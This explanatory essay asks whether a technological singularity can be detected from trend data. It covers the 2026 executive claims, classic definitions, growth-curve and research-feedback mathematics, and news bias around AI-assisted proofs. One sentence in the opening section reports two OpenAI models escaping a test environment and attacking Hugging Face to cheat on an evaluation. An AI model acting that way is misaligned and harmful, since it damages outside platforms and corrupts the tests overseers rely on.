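# Can a technological singularity be identified from trends in technological progress?

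## What a singularity is, and who says it has arrived

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast that past experience is no guide to what follows. In most versions, the cause is artificial intelligence (AI) that takes over the work of improving machines, so that progress no longer depends on how fast people can think. Writers disagree about what would happen and how anyone would notice it. For decades the term was used mostly in science fiction and futurism, but in 2026 several heads of technology companies applied it to the present. One can try to check that claim against data on technology, science and the economy.

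### The declarations of 2026

In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity" and described the progress of current AI agents as a dress rehearsal, as Shivam recounts in *AI singularity explained*. Elon Musk, who had already announced the singularity in January, wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X on 22 July. He was replying to a post about recent AI advances, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). These included an incident that month in which two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. In a podcast interview released three days after Musk's post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "We are now, like, in the singularity. This is the moment."

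Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, quotes an August letter in which Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. On 17 October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that the singularity had begun that year.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the sharpest complaint about the July statements in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, where he wrote that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined what they meant by the word. News outlets then supplied their own definitions. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took Altman to mean that the technology can now improve itself. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* defined the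 singularity as the point at which people can no longer keep up with that self-improvement, and Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* defined it as the threshold beyond which people cannot predict the technology's advance. These are different claims, because a system could improve itself slowly and predictably. Even the Collisons conceded that the term is "fuzzy and perhaps overworked".

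Clark is an exception. In the lecture, which he published in his newsletter, *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he defined the singularity as AI raising the pace of science and technology so drastically that people struggle to keep up. He supported the claim with cases, including AI's part in proposed solutions to long-open mathematical problems. The cases fit his definition, but the definition is about a pace, and measuring a pace requires counts over time.

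Other researchers rejected the July claims on substance. When a reporter asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, whether he thought the singularity had arrived, he answered, "No, and nor does Altman," according to the South African news site TechCentral (2026). Russell's reason, Shivam reports, was that Altman himself had forecast that AI might not do a "significant fraction" of the research at OpenAI until March 2028. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity."

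The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the situation to falling into a black hole, where a person crosses the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns, while "everything still seems the same as before". He saw only "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, because current systems do not keep learning after training. He said working with them is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) raises the same objection.

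If Bostrom's comparison holds and the crossing feels like nothing, daily experience can neither confirm nor refute Altman's statement. A falling astronaut who knew the black hole's mass could still calculate where the horizon lay. Locating a technological singularity in a similar way would require a tested account of what drives technological progress and good measurements of that progress.

### What the word has meant

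The oldest source is an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, which recalls a conversation with von Neumann about "the ever accelerating progress of technology". This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by growing without limit. Read literally, the claim would require some measured quantity to follow hyperbolic growth, a path whose formula reaches infinity at a finite date. One sentence in an obituary does not settle how literally von Neumann meant it. Long data series could confirm or refute the acceleration, but they could not establish the break in human affairs, because a historian would have to judge whether work, government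 and family life no longer existed in any recognisable form.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for the idea. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

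Two observations would together show that Good's explosion had happened. The first is a machine that outperforms the best people at every intellectual task. Rising test scores can come close to showing this but can't prove it, since no set of tests covers every task. Marcus uses a list of ten demanding tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and counts at most two that current AI can do. The second observation is that machines design their successors and each generation brings further gains sooner than the last. Trend data are well suited to testing this. One could plot AI capability and the share of AI research done by AI over time, and check whether capability grows faster as that share rises.

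A large share alone would prove little. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, pointed out to Live Science that people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age, and programmers have done so since the first compilers. Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand told TechCentral that AI companies will at first hold much of the evidence, so outsiders will partly depend on what the companies disclose.

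In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the same cause for the singularity as Good and added that it would limit our ability to predict. He argued that once minds greater than human ones drive progress, we reach "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought a singularity required superhuman intelligence, and that without it there would be only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. He wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

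If Vinge's limit had arrived, the kinds of predictions that used to succeed would start to fail, in many fields and at ever shorter range. Extending a trend line cannot reveal this, because whoever extends it assumes that the old model still holds. But the track record of such extensions could, and if extrapolations written down in advance keep coming true, that is evidence that the limit has not been reached. Altman's March 2028 forecast is hard to reconcile with a singularity of Vinge's kind, since he is predicting the date of a capability well over a year ahead.

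Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularized the term in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that each generation of technology speeds up the development of the next. He expected AI to reach human level around 2029 and people to merge with their machines around 2045. A machine with the full range of human abilities would support the 2029 prediction, and people doing part of their thinking on attached hardware would support the 2045 one. Marcus notes that we have clearly not reached the merger.

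This version relies on trend data more than Good's or Vinge's does, mainly a chart of historical milestones and curves of computing power per dollar. A steadily rising curve has no special point on it, so to get a date the forecaster has to add a threshold from outside, such as the computing power of a brain. The date is no more reliable than that threshold. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where some participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others suspected that the hardware fell short by a factor of up to ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold gap closes in about 20 years and a ten-billionfold gap in about 66, which puts the date at 2012 or 2058.

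Economists who write about a singularity usually mean a sharp and lasting rise in the growth rate of output. The rise would appear in national accounts, where world output might grow by 30 per cent a year instead of the current rate of about 3. This is the only one of the five definitions for which trend data alone could show whether a singularity has arrived, because it leaves out superhuman minds and the limits of prediction.

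Stripe's case for the singularity is of this economic kind. The company told Kahn that new sign-ups rose by 50 per cent in a year, that incorporations through its service for founding companies more than doubled, and that the median new customer of 2026 earned 50 per cent more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage. These figures cover only one firm's customers over some months. Kahn also reports a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis that found a 20 per cent rise in one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. More one-person firms do not necessarily mean that the economy as a whole is growing faster.

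### The symptoms Vinge expected

Vinge also predicted what people would see as the singularity approached. He expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work until true technological unemployment, long predicted, arrived. Science fiction writers already found that their most careful extrapolations led to a future they could not know, and he thought other creative people would find the same. Ideas would spread faster, and even radical ones would soon become commonplace. He recalled that new ideas had taken decades to reach the wider culture when he began writing. By 1993 the lag seemed to be about eighteen months, though he added that this "could just be me losing my imagination as I get old". He also expected the idea of the singularity itself to become commonplace.

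The idea of a singularity has certainly spread, but that is the weakest sign on the list because executives with something to sell have their own reasons to spread it. Employment and the speed at which ideas travel are better signs because they can be measured. On employment, Marcus sees the opposite of Vinge's symptom, with companies that boasted of replacing staff with AI quietly hiring people again. However, all of these symptoms would also accompany a long period of rapid but ordinary progress.

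Vinge's sign that a singularity is *not* coming is more useful, because a trend can show it. In that case, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of design. He guessed that the singularity itself would arrive faster than any earlier technical revolution and that the trigger would probably surprise even the researchers involved. This is hard to reconcile with Altman's view, as reported in The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, that AI has moved along an exponential curve with no single tipping point.

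### Growth rate, doubling time and the logarithmic scale

The growth rate of a quantity is its proportional increase per unit of time. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. If the growth rate per year is *g*, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*). An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year therefore doubles in about 23 years, and one that grows by 30 per cent a year doubles in about 2.6 years. Growth at a constant rate is exponential. Acceleration here means a rise in the growth rate itself, which shortens the doubling time.

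Take two invented series that both start at 100:

| Year | Series A | Growth over the year | Series B | Growth over the year | Doubling time of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | 100 | | |
| 1 | 200 | 100% | 200 | 100% | 12 months |
| 2 | 400 | 100% | 500 | 150% | 9 months |
| 3 | 800 | 100% | 1,500 | 200% | 8 months |
| 4 | 1,600 | 100% | 5,250 | 250% | 7 months |

By the definition above, only series B accelerates. Series A doubles every twelve months throughout, though anyone living through it would probably say that things were speeding up, because it gains 100 in its first year and 800 in its fourth. The two series look much alike on an ordinary chart, where both curve upwards, but a logarithmic scale distinguishes them. It gives equal height to equal multiplication, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 800 to 1,600. Series A becomes a straight line whose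 slope reflects its growth rate, and series B bends upwards.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth made the same point about the July statements. He told Live Science that from anywhere on an exponential curve, the curve looks "impossibly steep" ahead and "irrelevantly flat" behind. In series A, for example, every year's value is double the previous year's and half the next year's. Any year can therefore seem like a critical moment, and Seth concluded that people will be able to identify a singularity only in hindsight.

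### Fast, accelerating, or heading for a singularity

People who say the singularity is here often offer evidence for a weaker claim, either that progress is fast or that it is accelerating.

One growth rate and something to compare it with are enough to show that progress is *fast*. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled human and estimates the longest tasks a system can complete at least half the time. Shivam gives a length of about four minutes for a model from March 2024 and roughly twelve hours for early 2026. That is a 180-fold rise in just under two years, or a doubling about every three months. Few technologies have ever improved this fast.

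The same two numbers cannot show that progress is *accelerating*, because they are consistent with progress that was steady, sped up or slowed down. Detecting acceleration requires at least two growth rates, and therefore three measurements on the same scale, and the rates must differ by more than the error in measuring them. The scale must also measure the kind of progress in question. Shivam cites figures for the time between Anthropic's major models, which fell from 444 days to 186 and then to 73. Releases have become more frequent, but a company decides what deserves a new version number, so the series may tell us little about capability.

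To show that progress is *heading for a singularity*, one needs evidence that it is accelerating and reason to believe the acceleration will last until the point specified in the chosen definition. After its first five values, Series B could keep growing at a steady 250 per cent a year or run into a ceiling, and those values don't rule out either. It would help to have evidence of a cause that strengthens as progress continues, such as AI doing a growing part of AI research with undiminished returns, and evidence that no shortage of chips, energy or experiments will halt the acceleration first.

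Steady data do not exclude a singularity either. If Vinge was right that the trigger will come as a surprise, the curves might look straight until shortly before it. A claim that the singularity has already arrived goes further than any forecast, because the change described in the definition must already be visible. Altman's description of an exponential curve, taken literally, means progress at a constant growth rate, which may be very fast but is not accelerating.

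## The shapes that growth can take

An exponential curve, the shape Altman described, is one of several paths that a technology can follow. What separates these paths is how the growth rate changes as the quantity itself gets larger. Let *A* stand for the quantity, say the computing power that a dollar buys, and dA/dt for the amount it gains per unit of time at a given moment. Dividing dA/dt by A gives the growth rate *g* at that moment, and at that rate A doubles in ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 / g. (A quantity that doubles every year has a g of 0.69 rather than 1, because its gains compound during the year.)

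| Shape | Rule | Path over time | Growth rate | On a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | dA/dt = b | A = A₀ + bt | falls | rises ever more gently |
| Exponential | dA/dt = kA | A = A₀ exp(kt) | stays at k | straight line |
| Logistic | dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K) | A = K / (1 + (K/A₀ − 1) exp(−kt)) | starts near k, falls to zero | almost straight, then flattens at K |
| Double exponential | dA/dt = kA ln A | ln A = (ln A₀) exp(kt) | rises without end | bends upwards, never vertical |
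| Hyperbolic | dA/dt = cA^(1+e) | A = A₀ / (1 − t/t\*)^(1/e) | reaches infinity at t\* | bends upwards until vertical at t\* |

Here A₀ is the starting value, K is a ceiling, t\* is a finite date, and b, c, e and k are positive constants. The function exp(x) means 2.718 to the power x, and e is a separate constant. The paths in the last two rows are both superexponential, meaning that their growth rates keep rising.

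The logistic curve is easy to mistake for an exponential. When A has reached a tenth of its ceiling, its proportional growth rate is still 90 per cent of the original. At half the ceiling, that rate has halved but the absolute increases are at their largest, so the curve is steepest on an ordinary chart after it has begun to flatten on a logarithmic one. A ceiling on one technology need not stop progress in a whole field. Kurzweil describes computing as a series of S-curves, one for each paradigm, and the total can stay close to exponential as long as a new paradigm takes over before the old one levels off.

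### Why an exponential curve has no knee

Kurzweil also wrote that exponential growth starts out almost unnoticed and turns "explosive and profoundly transformative" beyond the "knee of the curve". *Singularity is near* (2005), a blog post about Kurzweil's argument, points out that exponential curves have no knees. The bend appears in a different place when the curve is replotted at a different scale, so it makes no sense to ask whether we have passed it.

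If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, a chart that ends in year 10 shows it staying near zero until about year 7, when it reaches an eighth of the chart's height. On a chart that ends in year 20, the value in year 7 is too small to see, and the bend, or "knee", appears around year 17. Moving along an exponential curve by a few years multiplies every value by the same factor, so the curve looks the same once the vertical axis is rescaled. The knee therefore always appears a few doublings before the right-hand edge. Charts of progress usually end at the present, which makes the knee seem recent.

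### The date at which a hyperbola reaches infinity

A hyperbola does have a special date, and one can calculate it from the rule dA/dt = cA^(1+e). Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate is g = cA^e, which rises with the level. Each small gain dA takes a time of dA / (cA^(1+e)). Adding up these times from the present level A₀ to infinity gives

t\* = 1 / (e · c · A₀^e) = 1 / (e · g),

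where g is the present growth rate. If e is zero, the growth is exponential and the sum has no finite value.

The constant e measures how strongly the growth rate increases with A. Each time A doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^e, and the next doubling time shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. The first four take 12, 9, 6.75 and 5.06 months, so A reaches 16 times its starting value after 32.8 months, compared with 48 months if every doubling took 12. The whole infinite series adds up to 12 / (1 − ¾) = 48 months, so A becomes infinite in the time that steady growth would take to double it four times. The formula gives the same date, since e is about 0.415 here, the initial growth rate is about 5 per cent a month, and 1 / (0.415 × 0.05) is about 48.

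The date is very sensitive to that ratio. If each doubling took nine tenths as long as the last, the whole series would take 120 months, although the first four doublings would take only about eight and a half months longer than in the previous example.

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, applied this reasoning to processors whose performance doubles every 18 months, a growth rate of 0.46 a year. He assumed that AI takes over the work of human engineers once it matches them, and that the growth rate then rises in proportion to AI's level, so that e equals 1. AI's level then reaches infinity 1 / 0.46, or about 2.2, years after the takeover. He also assumed that human intelligence was 100 times the level of machines in 2019, a gap that would take ten years of ordinary exponential growth to close. This gives a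 date around 2030. He offers the date as an illustration and expects the true one to be later, partly because random fluctuations can delay or prevent the singularity.

### How research could feed on itself

A reason for e to be above zero has to come from how technology improves. The usual starting point is a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies to software:

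g = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ.

A is now the level of the technology, E is the research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. A positive β means ideas get harder to find, since every advance uses up one of the easier ones. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate therefore falls as the technology improves, and steady progress requires ever more effort.

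The effort needed to keep growth constant depends on the returns parameter, r = λ/β. For the growth rate g to stay constant, E^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, which happens when the technology A grows r times as fast as the effort E. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* explains that if r is below 1, doubling the cumulative research input less than doubles the output. Its example of an r above 1 is long-run human history. A doubled population had twice as many farmers and also more people with ideas about farming, so food production more than doubled and the next doubling of the population came sooner.

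Automation closes the loop, because AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they improve, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out. Let AI do all the research, and let A measure how much research a unit of computing power can do. With a fixed stock of computing power C, the effort is E = C · A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

g = θ · C^λ · A^(λ−β).

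If r is below 1, the exponent λ − β is negative and growth slows but never stops. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic with e = λ − β = β(r − 1).

The value of r determines whether there is a finite date, but how soon it comes also depends on β and how fast A is growing. If A is doubling every year when automation is complete and β is 0.5, the date is less than three years away with an r of 2 and more than fourteen years away with an r of 1.2.

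I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that it might not, because diminishing returns can outweigh the feedback even when AI does all the research. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so the equation alone can't show whether an explosion would follow.

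### What stops a hyperbola

Nothing people build can grow to infinity, so real growth must depart from the curve before t\*. One possible reason is a ceiling. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) adds a braking term to the growth rule, like the one that turns an exponential into a logistic curve. The term is negligible at first and dominates later. He lists several possible ceilings for AI, including the limits of silicon chips or neural networks and a lack of training data for some skills. A ceiling may lie many orders of magnitude above the present level, in which case growth could follow a hyperbola through a huge range of capability over a short period.

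Scarce inputs can slow growth well below any such ceiling. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) argues that growth may depend less on what we do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". Jones's equation with E = C · A omits this constraint because it models research as only thinking. Epoch AI notes that progress probably also needs experiments, which may not require less computing power as software improves.

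Tasks that AI cannot do have a similar effect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as many tasks, some of which only people can perform. If AI does 90 per cent of them and no task can make up for another, research output can rise at most tenfold, however much computing power is available. With the degree of substitution in Tadepalli's calibration, the limit is nearer 370-fold. An explosion then requires AI both to become more efficient at the tasks it already does and to take over the remaining ones fast enough.

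Delay in the feedback loop is a less obvious obstacle to a singularity. Ord discusses a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which digital researchers run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year, the third half a year, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But this requires the time for one trip round the feedback loop, which Ord calls the generation time, to shrink towards zero. If every trip takes at least a week, only finitely many trips fit before any date. Each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite no matter how large the gains become.

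Some of these loops are much slower than others. Ord estimates that a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, better training methods take months, and changes to the software around a model can take seconds. He thinks the fastest loops would soon run out of improvements if the model stayed the same.

In the earlier example, suppose that each doubling is one trip round the loop and that no trip can take less than a month. A follows the hyperbola for nine doublings, until about month 44, and then grows exponentially, doubling every month. At month 48, when the formula reaches infinity, A is between 4,000 and 8,000 times its starting value.

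The formula must therefore stop describing the world by the finite date at the latest, but it cannot be used to predict how much earlier that will happen. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) model growth both as a smooth process and as a series of separate steps. The step-by-step versions never reach infinity and can be run past the date at which the smooth versions break down. The models also leave out resource limits, so their dates do not show when such limits will start to matter. A hyperbola that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population in 1960 reaches infinity in November 2026, but population growth left that path decades ago.

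Some measures can reach infinity without anything infinite happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If the system stops making mistakes, this average becomes infinite, while the share of correct answers reaches 100 per cent.

### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

Shrinking doubling times are not enough for a finite-time singularity. They have to shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Compare the three-quarters series with one whose doublings take 12 months, then a half of that, a third, a quarter and so on:

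| Doubling | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters series (months) | 12 | 9 | 6.75 | 5.06 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 48 |
| Fractions series (months) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1.50 | 1.33 | no finite total |

The fractions series is ahead for a long time, completing eight doublings in 33 months while the other series needs 43. But the sum of its doubling times, 12 + 6 + 4 + 3 + …, grows without limit, so it never reaches infinity. By month 48 it has doubled thirty times, to about a billion times its starting value. Someone who saw only the first eight doublings might well pick the wrong series as the one heading for a singularity.

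The double exponential in the first table behaves in much the same way. Ord suggests it would arise if each AI researcher's contribution grew with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another. Kurzweil preferred this shape to a hyperbola, and Ord quotes him as doubting that "infinite knowledge" could come from a finite world. A growth rate that keeps rising by a fixed amount, such as from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent a month, does not lead to a singularity either. Series B in the previous section follows this pattern, and its value would be finite in every year even if its growth rate rose by 50 percentage points a year for ever.

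*Economic growth under transformative AI*, by Trammell and Korinek, distinguishes three ways growth could accelerate. The growth rate could rise permanently to a new constant level. The Industrial Revolution was a rise of this kind, from near zero to more than 2 per cent a year worldwide. The growth rate could also keep rising without limit while output stays finite at every date, or it could rise fast enough for output to become infinite by a finite date.

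A large rise in the growth rate, such as world output growing by 30 per cent a year instead of 3, may be what many people mean by a singularity. Life might soon become unrecognisable, even though output would remain finite. A logarithmic chart would show a straight line that turns into a steeper one. Unlike the knee of an exponential curve, this corner stays at the same date however one scales the chart.

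Ord thinks AI could plausibly take a path like this. Progress would start at the exponential rate that human researchers sustain, then speed up as machines take over the work, with the growth rate rising as it does on a hyperbola. It would settle into a much faster exponential once the feedback loop cannot get shorter, and finally level off. Even a tenfold speed-up of research, with no further acceleration, would produce a decade of progress each year.

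## Why the news is a poor measure of the pace of progress

Most people who feel that progress is speeding up get that impression from the news, not from plotting data on a logarithmic scale. Stefan Bauschard (2026) argues from the news in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, published the essay on 28 November 2026, after six days of extraordinary announcements that looked to him like the start of a singularity.

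### The argument from six days

Bauschard opens with five events. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it with the company's model Claude. Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture about computation, five hours apart. A Stanford physicist posted a proposal on quantum gravity after months of work with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A historian using the same model took 22 minutes to name the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808. Meta's chief AI officer published an essay warning that superintelligence is arriving.

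Bauschard's argument rests on the premises that AI now produces new knowledge and that people use some of that knowledge to build better AI. He writes that this loop "is what the word Singularity was always about". In August Claude had improved an old bound related to the Riemann Hypothesis, and he calls the three months between that partial result and the claimed full proof "the real headline".

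He is more careful than most people who write about the singularity. He warns that several of the claims lack an independent check. He notes that no outside expert had examined any of six AI-written papers from Google, and that one of them, on factoring large numbers, describes a method far too slow to threaten encryption. He also mentions a rumour that a laboratory has found a fast factoring method, but says there is no public evidence for it. He says that his argument does not need all of the claims to hold, so showing that one or two are false would not refute it.

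### How well the claims have held up

The Riemann Hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where the zeta function equals zero. If it is true, the prime numbers stay close to their expected distribution. On 20 November Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. AFP's report in Gulf News, *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, stated that nobody had independently verified the claim.

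That changed within a day, when the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof on 21 November. Experts had already vetted the wording of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was the one in Mathlib, and several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* addresses the worry about using one computer to check another's work by noting that a bug in one checker is unlikely to recur in another.

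Bauschard thus understated his best case when he still called the proof "claimed" a week later. Mathematicians still lack an explanation they can read. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided in early December whether to award the prize. Its conditions include publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

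Anthropic and OpenAI both claim to have proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent, whose formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. There is a fast way to calculate the determinant, and Valiant conjectured that there is none for the permanent. Both proofs come with Lean versions, but NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes a warning from Anthropic's own documentation: "No human mathematician has checked the proof." Lean confirms that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to confirm that the statement means what the paper claims. By late November, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof had passed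 three independent machine checkers, but there was no public record of a full review by human experts.

Specialists will have to judge the quantum gravity proposal and the artist's identity, since no proof checker can settle either, and that will take longer. The essay from Meta's AI chief is an opinion and should not be counted as a result.

The six days offer less support for Bauschard's second premise, that AI's discoveries feed back into AI. His best example is a proof OpenAI released in October, which shows that the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows more slowly with their size than anyone had shown before. AI models spend most of their computing time on such multiplications. But the proof applies as the tables become arbitrarily large, and Root.cz notes that the practical value of such results depends on how efficiently they run on real hardware. Even if AI's discoveries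 do feed back into AI, progress need not speed up, and it slows if the returns parameter is below 1.

### From the laboratory to the reader

Both theorems are probably correct. But judging the pace of progress requires comparing these six days with others, and the news distorts that comparison at every stage.

If twice as many teams work on open problems, announcements of results may double even though no team has become faster. Teams also work on the same problems. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow after hearing that rivals were close to a solution, and that it reportedly spent millions of dollars and used 10,000 AI agents. When two companies prove VP ≠ VNP on the same day, readers get two announcements of essentially one discovery. In *I've been drinking wine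 in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) thought that even the techniques looked similar.

Companies and their employees then choose when to publish. Alpöge found his proof late on a Sunday night and asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about announcing it, according to the Associated Press report in WFTV's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*. He published on the Friday, the day after Anthropic's stock market debut. TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 'sacred object in mathematics'* reports that he called the timing "horrible" and rejected the cynical reading of it. Whatever his motives, the date affects the count. If he had announced the proof on Monday 16 November, it would have come a week before the VP ≠ VNP proofs of the 23rd, and no six-day period could have contained both.

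Editors then choose what to report, and in a crowded week they leave out a great deal. On the same Friday, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than the one OpenAI had released in September. It "would have been huge news" on another day, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The following Monday, three computer scientists posted a faster method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. The problem had been open for decades, and Aaronson quotes them as saying that AI had generated the main ideas. The next day, OpenAI released nine more papers. None of these is among Bauschard's opening five.

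When there is less news, editors can overstate progress. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* describes reports from October 2024 that an AI model from Meta had solved an "impossible" problem about whether physical systems stay stable. The model had found the required functions for 10.1 per cent of a set of randomly generated problems, compared with 2.1 per cent for earlier algorithms.

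Reporters also have to write before anyone has checked the claims. In AFP's first report Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the Riemann Hypothesis, called the proof "the biggest thing I think that's ever happened in mathematics", and added that he had not yet seen a manuscript. The machine check followed within a day. Science News' *Here’s why we care about attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis* describes how mathematicians were abuzz in 2018 about an attempt on the same problem by Michael Atiyah, a winner of both of the field's highest honours, although many researchers were sceptical. That attempt never won acceptance. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford released a proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI, so a count of that evening's announcements would have included two proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1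 million math problem* reports that readers soon found potential gaps in Masullo's proof, with AI's help.

Corrections arrive late and reach fewer people than the original reports. The Associated Press reported that Alpöge's work with AI had produced more than 250,000 pages, a figure he later explained was a joke. Roberts notes in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that some of the hundreds of findings OpenAI released in October later needed correction or withdrawal. Readers who count reported advances therefore include recent claims that are wrong, while most of the errors from earlier years have already been corrected.

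The last selection happens in the reader's memory. In *Availability* (1973), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, they played recordings of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 listeners asked which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names. A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis from last month is famous and recent, so it will weigh heavily when a reader compares recent progress with what they remember from 2023.

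Bauschard offers no count for any earlier period. He writes that any one of these events would have led the news a few years ago, which is probably true, but this describes how hard it has become to lead the news. To compare the pace of progress, he would need to apply the same standard for a striking result to six days in November 2026 and six days in, say, November 2023.

His three-month interval has the same defect, because there is no earlier interval to compare it with. It also may not measure progress along a single path. Anthropic described the August bound as an "unintended byproduct" of a request to resolve the hypothesis itself, and ETV Bharat reports that the company did not expect the methods behind the bound to lead to a proof.

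### How often chance produces a busy week

Even a perfect record of announcements would contain crowded weeks. Suppose that striking results arrive at random, with an average of m per week, and that no result makes another more likely. The chance of exactly k results in a given week is then

exp(−m) · m^k / k!,

where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, and 0! counts as 1. If m is 1, the chances of zero, one, two, three and four results add up to 99.63 per cent, so a week with five or more comes about once in 273 weeks. If m is 2, they add up to 94.7 per cent, and such a week comes about once in 19. Doubling the rate makes these weeks about 14 times as common.

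A single week with five or more results is strong evidence that the rate has doubled from one a week to two only if someone picked the week in advance. Such a week is about 14 times as likely at the higher rate. But people write essays about busy weeks because they are busy. At one result a week, about 17 per cent of years contain at least one week with five or more, compared with about 94 per cent at two a week. For an observer who watches all year and writes when such a week arrives, the evidence therefore favours the higher rate by a factor of only about five. The observer can also start the six- or seven-day period on whichever day gives the highest count, which weakens the evidence further.

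Real announcements do not arrive independently, since rivals respond to one another and a new model can solve several problems at once. Suppose results always come in pairs, with one pair every two weeks on average. The overall rate is still one result a week, but a week with five or more comes about once in 70 weeks, instead of once in 273 if results arrived independently.

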